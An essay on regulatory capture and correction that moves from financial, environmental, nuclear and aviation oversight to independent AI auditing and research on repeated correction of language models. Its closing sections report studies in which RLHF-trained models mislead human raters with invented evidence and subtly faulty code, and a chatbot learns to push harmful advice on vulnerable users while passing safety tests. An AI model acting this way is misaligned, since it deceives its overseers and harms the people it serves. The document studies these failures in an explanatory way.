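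A crisis makes the public angry enough to change this for a while. Ambitious politicians then have a reason to do the organizing that investors would not do for themselves, and a law passes. Later the public turns to other things, but the lobbyists keep working. Even if nobody is persuaded that the law was a mistake, agencies write the detailed rules late or weakly and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress trims the law.

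Parliament banned companies without a royal charter in June 1720, and the South Sea Bubble burst in September and October, as Hail and colleagues point out. The episode is therefore a better example of regulation that precedes a scandal, although Coffee traces the pattern of reform after scandal back to that year and treats the ban as an angry response to the bubble's collapse. The South Sea Company had supported the ban because it wanted to get rid of competitors.

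The speed of the retreat varies a lot. American securities and banking laws of the 1930s survived largely intact for about fifty years, whereas Congress and the regulators began cutting back the Dodd-Frank Act within a few years. Coffee thinks the 1929 crash had more vivid villains and that the laws were aimed at them. Dodd-Frank mainly targeted systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others. That danger is abstract, and reducing it means less lending, which borrowers and politicians dislike. A reform probably lasts longer when ordinary people can see what harm it prevents.

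Europe was slower to act after 2008, but it had not reversed its reforms when Coffee wrote in 2018. No single party can win control of the European Union as one can of Congress, so lobbyists find it harder to undo a law in Europe. If this is right, the last phase of the cycle depends on political institutions and is not inevitable.

Coffee thinks the weakened rules on bank capital and trading were still better than those before the crisis. He does not claim that reforms return to where they started, as a sine curve does. The 26-country study is little help in checking this, because Hail and colleagues found only 12 clear cases of deregulation in two centuries and left them out of the main analysis. They also would not have counted a budget cut, a late rule or a timid inspector as deregulation, though a reform can lose much of its force in these ways while the law stays the same.

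### Romano's case against laws made in a crisis

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, worries more that bad laws will persist than that good ones will fade. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014) describes how Congress legislates during a crisis, before anyone properly understands what went wrong, and adopts existing proposals that often fit the problem badly. The resulting law is flawed, and America's checks and balances make it hard to revise, so each crisis adds rules that later Congresses seldom remove.

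Voters and newspapers want action, so a legislator who asks for two years of study looks indifferent. Leaving the details to an agency lets Congress take the credit if the law works and blame the agency if it doesn't. Dodd-Frank called for 398 new rules. Four years later, the agencies had finished about half of them and missed 45 percent of the deadlines Congress had set.

Romano and Coffee sometimes interpret the same events differently. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to an expensive audit of companies' internal controls, which cost small companies too much. Coffee treats this as an error that regulators and Congress soon corrected, starting with a looser auditing standard in 2006. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano points out that Congress took eight years to exempt only the smallest companies.

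They could also disagree about the use of old proposals. Much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came from a list that the SEC had failed to get adopted in 2000. Romano would say its supporters had a ready-made solution and were looking for a problem to attach it to. But it could also be a sound idea that the industry had blocked. We can decide by comparing each provision with the failure it followed. Replacing the system under which accounting firms reviewed one another addressed a fault that Enron had exposed, but Dodd-Frank's requirement that companies report on minerals from conflict zones had nothing to do with the financial crisis. The same law can contain both kinds of provision, so Romano's criticism is persuasive about parts of these laws and much less so about the whole.

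Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date, so that Congress has to review them once it knows more, and trying out rules on a small scale first. This would help with honest mistakes, but if Coffee is right about lobbying, an expiry date would also delay the decisive vote until the public has stopped watching. Romano expects less intense lobbying over a temporary rule, since the losers know they will get another chance.

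### When scandals give the public power

The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee are more hopeful. Their book *Billionaire Backlash* argues that corporate scandals can help voters defeat well-organized companies. They explained the mechanism to Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*. Many people are vaguely unhappy about corporate power but have no settled opinion on, say, bank trading rules. A scandal turns a technical subject into a simple question of right and wrong, and everyone knows that everyone else has heard about the scandal. Persistent campaigners or officials can then push through a law they had already prepared.

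Culpepper and Lee surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries. In their experiments, participants who read published news stories about real scandals were fairly consistently more supportive of regulating companies than those who did not. Lee had expected stories about individual victims to increase support more than plain accounts of what the company did, but for the most part they did not.

In their main American example, even the financial crisis was not enough to secure a strong law. Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank bill in April 2010 when Senator Carl Levin questioned Goldman Sachs executives for 11 hours about emails in which staff disparaged investments the bank was selling to its clients. Republicans stopped blocking the bill almost overnight, according to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026). They still disliked it, but opposing it had become too embarrassing. As with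 WorldCom and the second MAX crash, reform needed a second shock, in this case a hearing that put particular people on television.

A scandal also rescued the European Union's data protection law, though this one involved leaked documents rather than a crash or a bankruptcy. By June 2013 members of the European Parliament faced more than 3,000 amendments, many of which originated with American technology companies. Days later newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance and the companies' part in it. The following March the parliament passed the bill with ten votes against.

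Scandals have much less effect when people have already taken sides. In 2015 journalists revealed that Exxon's own scientists had accurately modelled global warming in the late 1970s, while the company later stressed the uncertainty in public. When Culpepper and Lee later showed people this story, British, French and German readers and American Democrats wanted more climate regulation, but American Republicans did not change their minds.

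People can also split along party lines over a subject they know little about. Few Americans understood cryptocurrency when the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Both parties agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was guilty of fraud. But although the failure was visible, the public never agreed on its cause. Left-leaning media blamed weak regulation, while right-leaning media blamed Bankman-Fried, a large donor to the Democrats. In a survey soon afterwards, 31 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans blamed the crisis on a lack of regulation. The figure was 42 percent among Democrats who first heard the news from left-leaning sources and 12 percent among Republicans who first heard it from right-leaning ones.

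Prospect objects that the book's best examples are at least ten years old, and that audiences have since become more divided. California is a partial answer. The state passed a privacy law in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was found to have misused Facebook data, and technology companies immediately began trying to weaken it. In 2020 Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer behind the law, put to voters a stricter version that legislators may strengthen but not weaken. It won about 56 percent of the vote.

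Mactaggart's solution is a law that nobody can loosen, which protects it well from lobbyists but also makes its mistakes hard to fix. Romano's is the opposite. An expiry date makes mistakes easier to fix, but it gives lobbyists a chance to weaken the law. Which is better depends on whether bad design or later capture is the greater danger, and that may well differ between industries. Meanwhile, the companies promoted weaker laws in other states.

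### The cases that are easy to miss

Lee conceded to Grossmann that if researchers pooled every scandal, the overall effect might not be very big or very positive. The book is meant to show what scandals can do under good conditions rather than what they usually do. Anyone who reasons from famous reforms can easily confuse the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 feedback channels are captured. Correctors quietly repair 40 of them before anything goes badly wrong. Of the other 60, 30 fail in public and 30 never come to light. Twelve of the public failures lead to reform. Someone who studies only those 12 famous reforms will find a scandal before each one, and may conclude that scandals reliably produce reform and that reform requires a scandal. Both conclusions are false here, because only 12 of the 30 scandals led to reform and 40 of the 52 repairs happened without a scandal. The first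 mistake makes the optimistic argument look stronger than it is, and the second does the same for the pessimistic argument.

The 26-country study avoids part of this problem because its compilers collected scandals and regulations separately, so the data include scandals that led to no regulation and regulations that no scandal preceded. But the data cannot include scandals that a good law prevented, and they omit repairs that never became written rules. For example, rating agencies seem to have improved after 2002, well before any new law bound them, and a list of regulations would not show that improvement.

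The data also leave out hidden failures, because the study counted a scandal only if it caused a public outcry. Bernie Madoff's investment fraud nearly stayed hidden for longer. Whistle-blowers repeatedly warned the SEC and the press, but Hail and colleagues note that both took a serious interest only after falling markets forced Madoff to liquidate his funds in 2008. Until then, a count of scandals would not have included his fraud. Nobody knows how many similar frauds ended quietly or are still going on.

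More newspaper archives would not solve this. A better test would start with channels that are already compromised but that no scandal has yet drawn attention to. Researchers could make the correctors more independent in a randomly chosen subset of these channels, then compare both groups' reports with an independent measure of the truth.

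## Restoring independence without a disaster

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Everyone involved distrusted the audits, but they had caused no great scandal. The researchers made the auditors of randomly chosen plants more independent and had engineers repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors became far more truthful, and the worst polluters reduced their pollution. Repair is therefore technically possible without a disaster, but the record is mixed on whether people will attempt it without one.

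### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court, dissatisfied with government inspections, required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in wastewater and chimney smoke, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plant still chose and paid its auditor.

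Before the experiment began in 2009, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the rest got four changes:

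- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for an honest audit and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew this could happen but not where or when.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

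Near the end, engineers from the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Among other pollutants, they measured particulate matter in chimney smoke, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors had put 73 percent of readings between 75 and 100 percent of that limit, but only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in this range. The auditors had reported 7 percent of readings above the limit, and the engineers found 59 percent. A figure just under the limit is convenient to invent because the plant appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

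Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The reform reduced this by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. Because the firms were the same, this suggests that the change in incentives reduced the false reporting.

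Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the board was much more likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Making auditors more independent gave the board accurate information, but plants cleaned up only where they expected the board to punish them.

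### What the experiment could not separate

Because each reformed plant got the whole package, the experiment cannot show which change had the most effect. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, and auditors might simply keep a higher fee if no one checked their work. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect. But everyone in the reformed group got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

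A parallel experiment suggests that extra scrutiny is not enough. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the organization that funded the study, describes how recently retired board staff carried out extra government inspections, roughly doubling the number from two to four a year. The board cited more plants for violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

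The same report recommended that the board assign auditors at random, fix their pay and hire outsiders to check their work. In 2015 the board began to assign auditors at random, a change that grew out of the study rather than a disaster. The experiment lasted only two years, so it cannot show whether the auditors would have stayed honest for longer. The outsiders checking their work might eventually start to collude with them.

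This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that independence returns only after great damage, though conditions were unusually favourable. The regulator wanted better information and invited the researchers in. The study paid the auditors, so plants under the reformed system got free audits and had less reason to object. The SEC lacked these advantages in 2000, when the accounting firms defeated its plan to restrict their consulting. The delay before the reform also did harm, because the audits had been running for more than a decade while people nearby lived with the pollution.

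### Splitting the nuclear regulator from the promoter

The United States made a larger change without waiting for a disaster when it reorganized nuclear regulation. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, much as the FAA later did for aviation. In 1972 the commission opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor's core from melting if the reactor loses its normal coolant. Some of the government's experts doubted that the systems would work as the commission assumed, and critics accused it of playing down these doubts. In October 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved its research and development to another agency.

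When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, no accident at an American nuclear power plant had killed a member of the public. Safety was one of several motives for the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, the government wanted an agency that could concentrate on developing energy, and supporters of nuclear power stood to gain from a regulator that people trusted. The split therefore had backers on both sides of the nuclear debate, support that the reforms of auditing and credit rating lacked until a crisis.

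It did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open in March 1979. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that a repeat at higher power could be dangerous, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

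The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the NRC. The NRC had inherited its staff and habits from the old regulator, and despite its formal independence, it had no good way to learn from a near miss at another plant. The separation has still lasted more than fifty years, though pressure on it has grown recently. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and dismissed one of its commissioners.

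### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a better system for learning from events like the one at Davis-Besse, although it came only after a crash. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines' pilots.

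The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The agency that receives the reports is independent of the one that punishes, and pilots benefit from reporting honestly.

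Since 2007 the FAA and the airlines have also pooled data from flight recorders and voluntary reports. MITRE, a nonprofit research company, analyses the data, and the participants have agreed not to use them to punish anyone. If cockpit warnings about nearby terrain keep going off on a particular approach, for instance, analysts can find the pattern and the FAA can change the route before anyone crashes.

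Near-miss reporting can reveal a failure before it kills anyone, but it helps only if somebody acts on the data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter near Washington's Reagan National airport came within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to this information but left the helicopter route in place. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people.

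### A proposal for auditing AI developers

People are now trying to build independent assessment of AI before a disaster forces them to. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers currently decide whether to let outside assessors in and negotiate the terms privately. An assessor who publishes something embarrassing may not get access to the next model. There are also probably only a few hundred full-time specialists worldwide.

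A January 2026 proposal would give auditors access to internal documents, staff and models, and audits would cover the whole company as well as its products. It sets out four levels of assurance, the first of which matches the best current practice. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical means to reach the top two levels. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw a negative conclusion, as a financial auditor does. The proposal also calls for a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

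Companies could still choose their auditors, though standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues say fees should never depend on the findings, but recognize that an auditor might still go easy on a client to win more work. They consider payment by insurers or business customers, from a regulator's fund, or through an industry levy. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

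Insurers that would have to pay for the damage look promising, since they would lose money on an overly generous audit. American life insurers, by contrast, benefit from generous ratings on the bonds they hold. Another common safeguard limits an auditor to getting 10 or 15 percent of its revenue from one client, but this may be hard to apply when there are so few leading developers. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that already assess AI models, which gives them useful experience but also an interest in more auditing.

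### A simulation of captured evaluators

Dave and colleagues explored some of these choices in an October 2026 simulation of a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Developers are ranked by their scores on 13 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, while customers' satisfaction depends on the developers' true abilities. The main measure is the gap between the two:

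gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark

In one scenario, the evaluator earns money from the developers it scores. Developers choose how many versions of a model to submit, pay a fee for each, and publish the best result. Because scores contain some random error, picking the best one inflates the published score even if the model is no better. The best of ten equally good attempts will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. Developers who pay also get early information about how new tests are scored.

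The gap widened by 0.011 and 0.008 in the two runs where language models made the developers' decisions. These effects are small compared with developers' starting abilities, which range from 0.08 to 0.55, and two runs can suggest a direction but are too few to estimate the size reliably. The simulated market also had a built-in incentive to inflate scores, so the result is closer to a worked example than to evidence about real evaluators.

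The surprise checks in Gujarat and the PCAOB's inspections use secrecy to keep people from preparing for them. In the simulation, keeping the evaluator's tests private shrank the gap on ten benchmarks but widened it on three. The private tests weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones. A private test of medical reasoning, for example, gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, which developers had already worked hard to improve. Scores rose although the models were no more useful to doctors. Even a secret test still has to measure the right thing. Dave and colleagues did not check whether real private benchmarks have this fault.

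### METR inside Anthropic

The most ambitious real trial so far took place at Anthropic, which announced in October 2026 that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, much the same access as employees. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

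Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Faster progress leaves less time to repair one system before the next arrives.

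Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing. By contrast, readers of the PCAOB's inspection reports cannot tell whether a finding was removed.

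The access did produce a public disagreement. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without an outsider who could read both versions, the public would probably not have learned of the difference.

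METR was therefore financially independent for this work and willing to contradict the company. But Anthropic selected it, let it in and controlled what evidence it could publish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company to be a real check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The criticism of its authority is stronger, because METR's later findings show some willingness to disagree but gave it no power to make Anthropic act.

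A law could change who selects and pays the assessor and who gives the assessor access, but it could not supply a method of measurement. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again to check whether the auditor had reported truthfully. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a model may have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer. A second team could repeat a randomly chosen part of METR's work, which would reveal carelessness or favouritism but not a flaw in tests that both teams used.

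## Repeated correction of AI in theory and in the laboratory

The optimistic argument concludes that repeated correction converges, with each round leaving the system sounder than before. Researchers have worked out mathematically when this should happen for AI, and have tried repeated correction on small language models. It improves a system under certain conditions, most importantly that the corrector can see what the system has really done. Training on people's judgements can undermine that condition.

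### When updating a proxy is enough

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a designer who cares about several goods but can put only some of them into a system's objective. In their example of a content feed, the goods are advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The designers include only revenue and engagement. All four goods compete for limited resources such as users' attention, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

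The system keeps raising revenue and engagement. Once it has used up any slack, it can raise them further only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, and if it ever settles, those will have fallen to their minimum. This trade may be good at first, when revenue is scarce and well-being plentiful, but it gets steadily worse and eventually becomes a loss.

The proof requires that, for any level of utility, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If at least one neglected good can also fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever goods the proxy includes and however the system searches.

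The designer can avoid this by looking at the state of the world at regular intervals and then giving the system a new proxy or switching it off. To choose the proxy, she compares the goods by their sensitivity:

sensitivity of good i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is utility, sᵢ is the amount of good i, and C measures the resources in use. Sensitivity is therefore the extra utility from spending slightly more resources on good i. If the proxy contains the most sensitive goods, a small enough rise in the proxy also raises real utility. The designer can repeat this step, raising utility each time, until the most sensitive good outside the proxy is as sensitive as those in it.

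The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- The designer sees the true state at each update, because the sensitivities depend on it.
- The system wastes nothing. A wasteful system could destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.
- The system changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer looks, so that it does not overshoot the region where the trade is good.

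Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the system must not hinder the designer from changing its objective. They also prove a stronger result for a system that can hold every good outside its proxy constant. If the designer keeps pairing the most sensitive goods with the least sensitive, the process converges on the best possible state. However, they expect such a system to be very hard to build, because the list of things it must not change is long and partly unknown.

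### A worked example

This example adapts their content feed. The squares of the four goods can sum to at most 100, no good can fall below zero, and utility is the sum of the four. The feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. A good's sensitivity is 1/(2s), where s is the amount of that good, so the scarcest goods are the most valuable to increase, and the designer rightly tells the system to increase revenue and engagement.

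Suppose the system raises these two equally and takes equally from the other two. The last column shows what the designer would believe if her reports on diversity and well-being were captured and still showed 7 for each.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Real utility | Apparent utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 24 |
| 6.8 | 2 | 17.6 | 27.6 |
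| 7 | 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 28.1 |

A designer who sees the true amounts stops the system when every good is at 5. Utility is then equally sensitive to all four goods and at its maximum of 20. She has to check often enough, because if the system reached 7 units each of revenue and engagement between two checks, utility would be no higher than when it started.

Checking more often does not help when the reports are captured. Under the rule, she keeps the same proxy as long as revenue and engagement are below 7. When they reach 7, all four goods appear equal, and she concludes that she has found the best possible state, with a utility of 28. Its true utility is 16, the same as at the start. If she lets the system continue, apparent utility rises to 28.1 while true utility falls to 14.1.

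A scandal could correct her. If it reveals the truth when diversity and well-being have each fallen to 2, utility is 17.6, and she keeps part of the gain. If it comes when they have fallen to 1, utility is 16, and the whole gain is gone. In either case, she can then add the neglected goods to the proxy, and the system will bring utility back up to 20, because goods in this model can always recover. If they could not, she could at best hold utility at its level when the scandal came. The guarantee therefore depends on the damage being reversible.

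The designer might have become suspicious sooner if she had known that no combination of goods is worth more than 20, but the illustration assumes that she did not. Someone who knew this limit could detect the capture from the figures alone, much as George Kramer tried to do with the audit firms' inspection results.

### What fresh feedback adds

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, estimated how much a language model should gain from several rounds of feedback. They measured how far training had moved the model from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With reinforcement learning, the score from the gold reward model followed this curve:

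R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects how much training helps at first, and β reflects how quickly overoptimization reduces that benefit. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

Now suppose the developer covers the same distance in k equal rounds, and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

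The benefit of using k rounds instead of one is therefore β × d × log k.

Suppose that a single round does best at d = 10, which happens if α is about 3.3 times β. The score there is 10β. Four rounds over the same distance add 10 × log 4 × β, or 13.9β, for a total of 23.9β. The benefit grows slowly after that, because each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same 6.9β, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

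The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected it to fail for a very large number of rounds. It also assumes that the fresh feedback is accurate. This was true by definition in their set-up, because the gold model both supplied the comparisons and served as the standard of quality.

They named two problems that this set-up leaves out. Raters may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, as in an earlier experiment where a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball. A capable enough model might also manipulate its proxy, though their models were too weak to do so. In either case, the formula would at best describe how much better the raters think the model has become.

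### Four rounds of training

In May 2025 Wolf and colleagues tested repeated feedback directly by training a small language model (410 million parameters) through four rounds. In each round the latest model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger reward model picked the better answer in place of a human rater. The researchers then retrained the proxy reward model and the language model as usual. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

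The gap between the proxy score and the real score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, training the model too far drove its real score below zero, but by the fourth, the score stayed positive even when training moved the model just as far. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed slight overoptimization after the fourth. The formula predicts roughly this pattern of diminishing gains.

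The results depended a good deal on what each round carried over from earlier ones. The most reliable method kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the language model from its original state each time. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average real score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had narrowed the range of its answers, so a better reward model could do little to improve it. Blending the latest model with an earlier one improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs.

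Accurate new feedback therefore does not guarantee that a system will unlearn an old error. But a developer who has kept a copy of the original model can go back to it if someone recognizes the error. Institutions such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited its staff, seldom have that option.

Wolf and colleagues also considered whether repeated retraining must eventually converge. An existing theorem guarantees this if, among other things, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers of the model trained on it. Reinforcement learning does not generally meet that condition, so the theorem does not apply. The improvement they saw over four rounds is encouraging, but they used small models and a labeller that was always right.

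### Random mistakes and shared ones

Real raters are less reliable. In earlier studies, they agreed with one another only about 60 to 75 percent of the time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, imitated this disagreement by reversing a random 25 percent of the gold model's choices. They trained five reward models on the resulting data and gave each answer the lowest of its five scores.

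When the system picked the highest-scoring of many candidate answers, this method eliminated overoptimization even with a quarter of the labels wrong, and raised the final score by up to about 75 percent compared with a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the method also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

The method works because the five models tend to make different mistakes, so at least one of them will usually give a bad answer a low score. It protects much less against mistakes the raters share. If most raters are swayed by a confident tone, all five models will learn to reward confidence, and even the lowest score for a bad but confident answer will be too high.

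### Raters who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for shared mistakes of this kind in real people. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They then asked people to judge work the models produced before and after this training, without saying which was which.

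For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The model chose one of the answers and argued for it. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

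Training made people approve the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often but hardly changed how often the work was correct. People also became worse at judging it. The reading model was trained twice, once with a reward model specific to the task and once with a general one built from public comparisons of chatbots.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
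|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance after the model was trained. They were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

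The untrained reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers, sometimes defending one choice and then choosing the other. The trained model argued consistently, picked out passages that seemed to support its answers, and invented convincing evidence, including statistics. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because their raters also relied on a few simple tests. After this training, its faulty programs tended to pass every test the raters wrote and were harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's passed 58 percent, but the rater recognized only the untrained model's program as wrong.

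This breaks the assumption that fresh feedback is accurate, and extra raters may not fix the problem. Once raters are wrong more often than right about some kind of answer, adding more of them makes the result worse. Suppose, for illustration, that three raters judge each answer independently and the majority decides. With the approval rates in the first row, a majority would approve 37 percent of wrong answers before training, slightly fewer than a single rater would, and 72 percent after training, more than a single rater would.

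Wen and colleagues ran only one round, so they did not feed the mistaken approvals back into training. The raters were also short of time, and would presumably have caught more errors with hours to spare. When the researchers trained the models on whether the work was actually correct, the work improved and misled people far less often. An accurate check can therefore remove the incentive to mislead, but two simple tests were not enough to check a program accurately.

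The researchers also tried to bypass the raters by looking for signs of error in the model's internal activity. Their method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the model that had learned on its own to mislead people.

### A few users who are easy to please

A model usually has no information about its paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users lack this protection because a chatbot that learns from its own users' ratings can adapt to each person.

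Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to lie about bookings, also trained one to talk with simulated users about personal problems. Most users rated good advice highly, but a few, whom the researchers described to the chatbot as gullible or dependent, gave high ratings when it encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else suitable advice, which earned the highest total rating.

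In the worked example, the welfare of these users would be a neglected good that still appears to stand at 7. This violates the condition that the designer sees the true state. Average ratings look excellent, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original model. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of encountering no vulnerable users. The chatbot's written reasoning was not much help either, because it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

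The researchers then tried two ordinary remedies. One was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This hardly reduced the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests and so made the problem harder to see.

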